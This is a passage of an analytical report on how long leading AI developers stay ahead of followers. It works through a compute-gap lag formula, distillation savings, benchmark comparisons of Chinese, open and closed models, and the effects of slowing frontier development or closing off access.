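With a follower-only saving of *s*, the lag becomes ln(R/s) / ln 15. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A slightly shorter lag of 6.5 months would make R/s equal to 15^(6.5/12), or about 4.3, and *s* about 3.7. That is consistent with Epoch AI's tentative judgment that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably doesn't close it.

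The agreement is weak evidence, because any error in the other numbers changes *s*. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. With the same 6.5-month lag, *s* would range from 2.3 to 23. If *R* is 16 but methods improve 10× a year instead of 3×, *s* falls to 1.9.

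A short lag does not prove that followers have a large advantage of their own. Even a 6.5-month lag is possible without any savings that only followers get, if effective compute grows about 167-fold a year. With compute growing 5× a year, methods would have to improve 33-fold a year. That is much faster than most estimates, though still within the very wide range Epoch AI considers plausible.

### When the compute gap widens

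A constant *s* can offset a constant compute gap, but not one that keeps growing. If the leader's compute grows 5× a year and the follower's grows 3×, then *R* grows by 5/3 each year. With methods still improving equally for both, the lag grows by

ln(5/3) / ln 15 ≈ 0.19 years, or about 2.3 months, per year

A lag of 6.5 months would grow to about 11 months after two years and 18 after five. To keep the lag at 6.5 months, the follower would have to raise its own saving from 3.7× to more than 10× in two years, so distilling only as well as before would not be enough.

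These growth rates are close to those Epoch AI found in data up to January 2025. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9× a year for leading Chinese language models and 4.8× a year for those developed elsewhere, which also implies 2.3 months of extra lag a year. Those estimates are based on the ten largest models in each group at any time, and other methods give smaller differences. Using only the largest model gives 3.1× and 4.2×, which adds about 1.4 months a year. Another statistical fit gives 3.5× and 4.3×, which adds one month.

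In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between Chinese and American developers had not changed much, but expected it to grow in the near term because of American data-centre construction and limits on China's chip supply. If the overall gap has been stable, the formula doesn't predict a growing lag for that period, even though the gap between the largest training runs has grown.

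### Shorter leads without a smaller gap

The formula shows how much shorter the lag becomes when both developers progress faster:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly improvement in methods | Lag with R = 16 | Lag with R = 16 and s = 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 30 months | 16 months |
| 2.5× | 3× | 17 months | 9 months |
| 5× | 3× | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| 5× | 10× | 8.5 months | 4.5 months |

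(The 2.5× row uses the rate at which the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing, according to Epoch AI. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever.)

The compute gap is sixteenfold in every row, so the fall in the lag from 12 months to 8.5 doesn't mean the follower is catching up in compute. If growth in compute slowed for everyone, the lag would lengthen without the follower doing any worse.

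Even a lead of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from many benchmarks, a sixteenfold difference in effective compute corresponds to about 0.47 units, or 44 percent of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If savings available only to the follower cut the compute difference to 4.3-fold, the capability gap is still almost a quarter of that distance. Both percentages depend on the researchers' uncertain estimate of how much compute raises capability.

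The capability gap between the leader and a follower would be larger if AI began to speed up its own development. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a capability scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of the scale in about the last three months. Under the paper's equations, a follower six months behind trails by only 0.06 at the start but by about 0.7 at the end. These numbers come from an assumed scenario, but accelerating progress would also widen the gap under other assumptions.

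### Where the formula fails

The assumption of equal methods is false if the leader has better techniques that it keeps secret. If those techniques double the leader's efficiency, they effectively double *R*, which adds about three months to the lag at a growth rate of 15× a year.

The estimated lag also depends on which compute is counted. OpenAI's lead over Z.ai and MiniMax was larger in total research and development compute than in final training runs, and using the research and development ratios (23 and 35) would raise the lag from 12 months to between 14 and 16. Neither measure is clearly right, because experiments affect the quality of a developer's methods but don't add directly to the compute in its final model.

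The follower's own saving probably depends on how far it is behind the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, diffusion closes about 11 percent of the capability gap each month, so a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. If real diffusion works this way, a follower that falls further behind will learn more from the leader, and the lag will grow by less than the formula predicts.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but developers release models at intervals, so the measured lag can change by months depending on who releases first. The formula treats effective compute as a good measure of capability and does not account for whether the leader's extra compute is worth having.

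### The argument that small budgets catch up anyway

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that extra compute eventually gives the leader very little. Their "meek" models come from a developer whose budget never grows. They start from a scaling law for the prediction error, or loss, L, of a model trained with effective compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

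Each tenfold increase in C cuts the loss above the fixed 1.7 by about 30 percent, so each successive tenfold increase lowers the loss by less.

In their example, a rich developer and a meek one both begin with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better methods multiply effective compute by 2.8. The rich developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Its effective compute therefore grows 14×, while the meek developer's grows 3.9×. The equations give these results:

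| Years from the start | Rich developer's spending relative to the meek one's | Gap in loss | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero, even though the rich developer is spending far more by the end. With an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

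The last column shows how long ago the rich developer had the meek developer's present effective compute. This lag grows by almost six months each year. So even if loss is a good measure of what matters and the argument is correct, it shows only that a long lead can stop mattering, not that leads stay short.

Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to think that models' capabilities converge as their losses do. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so they eventually converge too. The researchers also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. That amount grows as the models converge. Even after 20 years, though, their formula gives only about 220 tokens, although real readers would need more.

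Convergence should come faster for people who only run models. The paper assumes that the effective size of the model a user can afford at a fixed price per token grows 9× a year. A model ten times larger corresponds to 100 times as much training compute, so a user with a fixed budget quickly approaches the best available model.

The data fit this case better than the one about training. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best scores on MMLU-Pro. The team had no training-compute figures, so it compared models by parameter count. That comparison was inconclusive, with a gap that seemed constant or growing. A brief for general readers, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), calls the evidence on commercially available models suggestive but sparse. A customer's access to a good cheap model is also weak evidence that a small developer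 could have trained it.

### Whether returns on real tasks diminish in the same way

Loss on a fixed body of human text has a lower limit, but an AI system's ability to do useful work may have no comparable limit. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let an AI system learn things it doesn't learn from ordinary text. They also find that the developer with more compute keeps its advantage for longer on tasks in which several steps must all succeed.

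*Two AI Metrics Diverged* works out when two developers' scores should converge. On any measure with an upper limit, they converge as long as both developers' effective compute, C, keeps growing exponentially. Without an upper limit, scores that grow in a regular way converge only if they grow more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow. If scores grow with log C, the gap keeps widening when one developer's compute grows faster than the other's.

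Two measures of the same skill can therefore give opposite answers. Let a model fail at each step of a task with a small probability ε, independently of the other steps. The longest task it can finish with probability *q* then has about

n = −ln q / ε

steps. If the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, success on a single step rises by less than one percentage point. But the length of task the model can finish half the time rises from about 69 steps to 693. A customer who checks the work after every step would hardly notice the difference, while one who wants to leave the model alone on a long project would find it much more useful.

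The paper illustrates this with task lengths measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A task's length is the time it takes a person, and the paper assumes that the length of task leading models can complete half the time doubles every seven months. In its example, a developer with a constant budget starts level with the leader at GPT-4's release and then advances at about 55 percent of the leader's pace. By the paper's formulas, in early 2030 the leader's model could complete tasks of about 320 hours half the time, compared with eight hours for the other developer's model. On one-hour tasks, the leader's model would succeed 99 percent of the time and the other model 86 percent. By 2040 their success rates on one-hour tasks would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the gap between the task lengths they could complete half the time would still be growing.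 The paper presents these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

If both developers' scores depend on effective compute in the same way, however, the follower is the same number of months behind whether one measures errors or task lengths. Those months may matter little for transcribing speech but a lot for finding a software flaw before an attacker does.

The gap on a limited measure first grows and then shrinks, so convergence can also take a long time to begin. The team expects leading capabilities to spread widely in some fields and stay concentrated in others. This seems more reasonable than a general rule about whether compute keeps its value, but a customer or government still has to decide which kind of measure fits its purpose.

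### Efficiency and spending

The lag formula takes growth in compute as given, but better methods may change how much developers spend. Epoch AI argued that spending would rise, contrary to the popular belief that DeepSeek's efficiency had reduced the need for chips. Better methods improve the model that a large training run produces (the performance effect), which makes the run more attractive. They also make AI services cheaper, so businesses may use those services in place of other inputs, including human labour.

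Some people make a similar case by citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads to higher total consumption. Epoch AI doubts the analogy, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces energy use overall. It thinks the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI when AI gets cheaper. In the standard textbook version, spending on AI relative to other goods is proportional to

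price^(1 − σ)

If the price falls tenfold, relative spending rises about 3.2-fold when σ is 1.5 and falls to about a third when σ is 0.5.

Epoch AI says that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while methods were improving rapidly. The cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5× a year, according to its statistics page. Efficiency therefore doesn't have to reduce spending, though it may not have caused the increase, since investors may have had other reasons to spend more. *Cut Off*, Leicht's essay about access to advanced AI, argues that efficiency may make the capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos very cheap next year without making its successor any cheaper than Mythos was.

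Spending could still level off. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of American GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, then its share fell after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI accepts that AI could follow the same path if its uses run out. It expects AI to differ because AI could replace workers, whose pay makes up about 60 percent of American GDP, roughly a hundred times what the country spends on computing hardware.

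Higher spending doesn't automatically lengthen the leader's lead, because followers have the same reason to spend more. If both budgets grow at the same rate, *R* stays constant and the lag in months gets shorter. *R* grows only if the leader can increase its funding or chip supply by a larger percentage than followers can. Chinese developers may have trouble keeping up because export controls limit their access to chips.

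The leader's willingness to invest also depends on where the saving comes from. Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to improve even the largest models, which gives leaders a reason to train on more compute. Distillation gives them no such reason, and Leicht argues that a leader will struggle to recover its research costs if a rival can distil its model within six months. If so, savings that only followers get could slow the leader's spending as well as help followers catch up.

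## How long leads over followers have lasted

Leads in AI have been short, as measured by benchmark scores. Since early 2024, the best available model has typically kept first place for about seven weeks. In 2026 the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about half a year. News reports often merge these comparisons, even though the companies that trade first place have roughly similar amounts of compute and most developers of open and Chinese models have much less.

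### How to read a lag off a curve

Most of these figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's statistics page. On a graph, the best score looks like a staircase, with a step wherever a better model came out. A follower's gap is its vertical distance below the staircase, in points. Its lag is the horizontal distance back to the staircase, in months. If the staircase were a smooth slope, one would follow from the other:

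lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

An 8-point gap is a lag of 6.9 months if scores rise 14 points a year. Models without long reasoning gained only 6 points a year, and at that pace the lag would be 16 months.

The lag also depends on what counts as a tie. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out on 24 April 2026 and scored 149.73, 0.27 points below GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025. If a follower has to equal the leader's score exactly, V4-Pro had not yet matched GPT-5, and its lag was at least 8.5 months. When Epoch AI compares countries, it treats scores within one point as equal and counts from the last day on which the leader's best score was no better than the follower's. GPT-5 Pro, at 150.48, was within a point of V4-Pro and stayed in first place until 18 November 2025, so by this rule the lag was 5.2 months. The uncertainty range on each score is nine or ten points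 wide, so we can't tell from the data which lag is right.

### Leading laboratories with similar compute

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

Companies have kept the lead for longer than individual models because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. Its o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, and together the two models kept OpenAI in the lead for more than six months. The scores and release dates in the index data imply an even longer OpenAI lead in 2025, lasting seven months from the release of o3 on 16 April to the release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Only other OpenAI models took the lead during that period.

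However, tiny margins can decide which model leads, because Epoch AI ranks models by its best estimates of their scores and ignores statistical uncertainty. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, just below GPT-5.5 Pro, which stayed in first place with 161.29. Old scores also change when Epoch AI adds new tests. In the data it published with its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63, which would have given Google the lead for two weeks in February. In the later data, it scored 155.07 and never led.

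A more useful measure of how far rivals trail is the time each took to reach a fixed level. This table uses GPT-5's score of 150 and the later data:

| Developer | First model at 150 or above | Release | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 6.0 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
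| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 8.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 9.4 |

Anthropic came within 0.4 points of GPT-5 in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. xAI was still about a point short in April 2026. So even among American companies with very large budgets, the lag ranged from about three months to more than eight.

The rapid turnover among leading models is weak evidence about followers with less compute. If a training run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, a model that takes the lead after seven weeks was already in training when the model it overtook came out, so its developer could have copied at most some late improvements. That developer also had enough compute for a run of the leader's size, so its speed doesn't show how long a developer with a tenth of the compute would take.

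### Open models against closed ones

According to Epoch AI, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025. In its update covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag was four months and the gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points.

At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should mean a lag of nearly seven months. The reported lag is shorter mainly because of a generous rule for ties. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counts the open model as having caught up if it beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would raise the average lag to six months. The rise from three months to four is small by comparison, and the second period lasted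 only five months.

In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put the general lag of open models at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used its own tests to measure the lag in hacking skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

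AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025, so the lag in hacking skills appears to have shortened. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict how long open models will take to match those jumps. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a later measurement for Epoch AI. On a version of the index that covers only cyber skills, Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The tests differ from AISI's, so the two results don't show that the lag grew again.

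### Chinese models against American ones

Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models covers lags of 4 to 14 months. The longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Anthropic had passed GPT-4 only two or three months earlier, so most of that lag reflects OpenAI's lead over everyone, including other American companies.

By late 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3. In the newer index data, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, put the Chinese lag at about six and a half months in late 2026.

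Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so the Chinese lag has closely resembled the lag of open models, and journalists easily confuse the two lags. For example, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents AISI's cyber result as a general comparison between countries, although AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described a "six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 and credited it to Epoch AI. The figure appears to come from Barry's analysis, which compares open and closed models and covers only cyber skills.

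The same Tom's Hardware article argues that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder, but it doesn't say who calculated that number. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open models were three to six months behind. It also cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to chips. Delayed releases alone could produce a nine-month lag, because under Epoch AI's method a country's lag grows by a day for every day without a better model. A lag of six and a half months would reach nine after about eleven weeks. Nine months would also be well within the range of lags since 2023.

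### Why estimates for the same model disagree

GLM-5.2 is a useful example because many people tested it. Besides AISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared it with earlier models. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports two tests with private questions, and the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* takes lags from the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI also quotes Zhipu's own claim about coding.

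| Measure | Source | Earlier model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's claim about coding | CAISI | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Under 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Overall capability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Long cyber attack | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
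| WeirdML, unusual machine-learning tasks | Hindustan Times | Not named | 7 months |
| SimpleBench, trick questions | Hindustan Times | Not named | 12 months |

Part of the pattern comes from benchmark tuning. Developers can train for tests whose questions are public, deliberately or not, more easily than for private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis by the researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle, found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Hindustan Times gives the same figures as a comparison of Chinese and American models. One exception is a new private exam of office work, on which GLM-5.2 beat the then two-month-old GPT-5.5. Ihle interpreted the mixed results to mean that America's lead had stayed about the same.

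Results also depend on how testers run the models. Interconnects attributes much of the difference between CAISI's results and Epoch AI's to CAISI's private benchmark and its unusual way of scoring another test. It adds that both use simple set-ups, in which a model works on a coding task with basic commands and a fixed budget of tokens. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so the results may not match what customers see. Models with equal scores can also differ in how much they cost to run. Hindustan Times describes a study in which a DeepSeek model needed 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model for basically the same result.

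A saturated test, on which the best models score close to the maximum, hides the leader's progress. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. The arrival of a new kind of model can have the opposite effect and make the gap look larger. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest lag at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, while Ihle finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 a month later. Both could be right, because R1 added the long reasoning that OpenAI already offered and V3 lacked.

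Saturation also explains how a follower can score only a few percent below the leader and still be half a year behind. If a leader gets 97 percent on an old test and a follower gets 94, the follower scores about 3 percent lower but makes twice as many mistakes, and it may have needed many months to get that far. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GLM-5.2 scored about 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro. At 14 points a year, that difference takes about seven months to make up. The index has no natural zero, so the 5 percent isn't meaningful by itself.

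Other percentages depend just as much on the choice of tests. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Also in June, Hindustan Times put Claude Fable 5 about 17 percent ahead of GLM-5.2. By November the best American model led the best Chinese one by 38 percent on the Artificial Analysis index, 65 points to 47, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests.

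Counting unreleased models would probably make the lag longer. Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their best systems for safety or commercial reasons, so the public record can miss the frontier. Its June data list an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score, so the model that AISI found so strong in April could not count towards the American lead.

### The lag and the compute gap

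The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. With a gap of this size, China has so far lagged by about half a year on benchmarks. This record can't show how long the lag would be without distillation or open research, but 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of 13 months based on compute alone.

It is harder to tell whether the lag moves with the compute gap, because nobody has published both figures for the same parties over several years. The best partial evidence is the growth of the largest training runs. Until January 2025, these runs grew faster outside China than inside it, which should have lengthened the lag by a month or two each year. Instead, the lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about half that. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, from August 2026, calls it odd that American companies have such a large lead in resources and still can't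 get further ahead.

Measured in points, though, the American lead seems to have grown. The Chinese model that passed GPT-4 in May 2024 was probably no more than about three points behind the best American model. OpenAI released GPT-4o that month, and a later version of it scores 129.4, compared with 126.0 for GPT-4. Two years later, in the same data, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by almost eight points. The lag in months still shrank because the best models were improving much faster. This comparison uses only two dates, and a single release on either side could change it by several points.

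Comparisons between pairs of models don't show a steady relation between lag and compute savings either. V4-Pro came within a fraction of a point of GPT-5 after 8.5 months with about a seventh of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed fell about 15× a year, close to the middle of the catch-up estimates, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of xAI's Grok 4 in less than five months, with about 120 times less compute by another speculative estimate. The second pair had the larger compute gap despite the shorter lag because Grok 4 used so much compute for its score, which also distorted some catch-up estimates.

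## Whether followers could keep up if the leader slowed or closed access

Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind American ones while they could query American models, read American papers and rent American chips. Some people in AI want American companies to slow down, and others want them to cut off their rivals' access. Either change would take away some of the advantage of going second. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for "pacing" AI development.

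### Why copying can't put a follower in front

Distillation can teach a follower only what the leader's model can already do, so it stops helping once the follower has caught up. An Economist article republished by Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

A follower has its own researchers and chips and can keep working whatever the leader does, so it can overtake a leader that slows down enough. To overtake the leader, it needs enough compute and good enough methods to reach the next level of capability unaided, which may take much longer than matching the leader's present model.

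The argument applies to followers with much less compute. If only one of the big American companies slowed down, another would probably take the lead within months, so the estimates and scenarios below treat the leading American developers as a single leader.

### How far behind Chinese developers would be on their own

On 3 December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American advances. The article uses Epoch AI's seven-month average as the measured lag and adds the time China gains by following. It bases that gain mainly on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

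The first step uses only compute. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the sixteenfold American advantage, which already allows for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, should be worth about 13 months. In the lag formula, this implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year:

ln 16 / ln 13 ≈ 1.08 years, or 13 months

The second step estimates how much of this lead distillation recovers. The Institute put it at about 6.5 months, based on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1. 80,000 Hours likens the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two descriptions agree, because four times as many chips would cut the effective gap from 16× to 4×, and at 13-fold yearly growth a fourfold difference equals 6.5 months.

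Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives almost exactly the measured lag, but the match could result from errors in the two steps cancelling out. DeepSeek distilled its own model into small ones, and those results are a poor guide to how much a large model gains from training on Claude's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the campaigns Anthropic reported in February had a very mixed impact, and that nobody knows how much use went untracked.

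The size of the compute gap is also uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. At the same growth rate, that amounts to ten months, so distillation would have to account for less than four months.

The 13-month figure also doesn't describe a complete cutoff. It assumes that Chinese methods are as good as American ones and improve as quickly, but some of the Chinese methods come from American papers, former employees and leaks. For similar reasons, ChinaTalk suggests that the total gain is probably a bit more than 6.5 months. It would also add about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The headline figures don't seem to include those two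 months.

Saif Khan estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Hindustan Times gives no method for his estimate. The article puts the present gap at three to six months, so doubling it would mean roughly six to twelve months, less than ChinaTalk's figure. Khan's and ChinaTalk's estimates both imply that distillation closes about half of the gap that would otherwise exist.

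Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives much larger numbers. It describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing technology to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. The longer gap assumes that China loses access to smuggled chips as well as models, and both figures come from an informal account of China's plans rather than a calculation.

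### If the leader limits its compute or automated research

If every leading American developer had to give up half the compute it uses for training and research, it would lose just over three months of progress, assuming effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Giving up three quarters would set it back 6.5 months, enough to erase the present lead if distillation kept working as well as it does now. ChinaTalk reasons similarly, since each step up in capability requires multiplying compute, and concludes that limits of this kind would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

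A limit on growth is more serious than a one-time cut, because the loss accumulates. The table below uses the Institute's numbers and assumes that the follower's own effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year. At half pace, the leader takes two years to make the progress it used to make in one.

| Leader's pace | Time until the follower draws level, using distillation | Time until the follower can pass the leader unaided |
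|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 26 months | 52 months |
| Half | 13 months | 26 months |
| Full stop | 6.5 months | 13 months |

If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in 6.5 months. With nobody left to copy, it then stays at that level for another 6.5 months, until it has enough effective compute to advance on its own. So the leader does gain time, as the water-skier argument implies, but it still loses its lead if it stays slow for long enough.

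The dates in the table are probably too early. The follower would lose little for the first few months, since it could still query the leader's existing models and read existing papers. After that it would have weaker new models to distil and fewer new methods to copy or steal, which is why Lifland and colleagues expect limits on American companies to slow China too. Suppose that better methods contribute a threefold improvement to the 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute, and that methods improve at half the usual pace once American research stops. The follower's effective compute would then grow about 7.5-fold a year, and it would need 16 or 17 months instead of 13 to pass a stopped leader.

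Limits on automated research could be worse for the leader. If American companies stopped using AI systems to do research and Chinese companies didn't, Chinese methods might start improving faster than American ones, and China would no longer need to copy anyone. But according to Hindustan Times, researchers at Chinese laboratories think AI systems that build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that developers who rely on distillation won't have.

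Followers would also need chips. Parrack argues that as AI improves, compute increasingly speeds up research, because it runs more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. A leader that limits itself by leaving chips idle loses that speed while the limit lasts, but it can start using them again if a rival gets too close. It couldn't do that if the limit had stopped it from buying the chips.

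### If the leader keeps building but delays release

Suppose American developers build at full speed but hold each new model back for an extra six months to test its safety. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so the delay would immediately prevent them from distilling each new model until its release. The effect on followers would be gradual, because they could still buy access to older models and learn from them.

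If a follower always trails the best public model by 6.5 months, it would end up 12.5 months behind the best unreleased one. The Institute estimates that a longer release delay would hardly widen this gap, because the follower's own compute would keep it within about 13 months of the leader. ChinaTalk is more cautious and expects a delay to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

The true gap might widen by less than the delay because followers can still benefit from the leader's work in other ways. The leader's staff can still change jobs, and the companies that make its training environments can still sell similar ones to its rivals. If the leader announces its results before release, followers also learn early that the capability is possible. Stealing the model's parameters would become more tempting, since there would be no other way to access the model.

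If the leader delayed its releases by six months, a follower that turned out not to depend on distillation would seem to catch up on public benchmarks, even though the leader's internal models would be as far ahead as before. The leader would also lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that the lost revenue would necessarily go to Chinese developers.

### Early effects of closing access

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the American government cut off part of this help without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. On 19 November, a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

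*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes the first effects, citing unnamed sources. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The safeguards have also slowed Moonshot AI, which has started to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more.

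These reports cover only two companies, and the two restrictions came so close together that their effects will be hard to separate, though the timing of those effects may help. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to have the earlier effect because they hamper post-training, while the loss of rented chips hampers the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

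ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Losing that third once would set China back by only about two months at 13-fold yearly growth, so the six months in the title seem high.

Distillation will probably become harder but not stop. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some of these resellers also sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When an American model writes software, the code and most of the model's actions remain visible, so a follower can test the code and train on what works. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, adds that once one Chinese developer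 has absorbed the gains, others can freely distil from its models.

### What followers can do for themselves

Followers could still use published methods if the leader slowed down or stopped selling access, and Chinese developers have made their own advances, such as the memory-saving attention technique in DeepSeek's models. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that distillation, or training on a leading model's answers, gives developers a very good starting point for training a model to reason. But Beren strongly disagrees that most Chinese progress depends on distillation or would slow substantially without it. Moonshot has also said that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes, not distillation.

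A follower may lack the compute to find enough good ideas. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to innovate faster than those with many, since having more chips lets a developer run more experiments. Chinese innovations also spread to American companies, so they don't give China a lasting advantage.

China has plenty of talented people. More than half of the top researchers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times. But many of them work in the United States. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies AI in China, cites research on 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of compute gives researchers less freedom to try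 new ideas.

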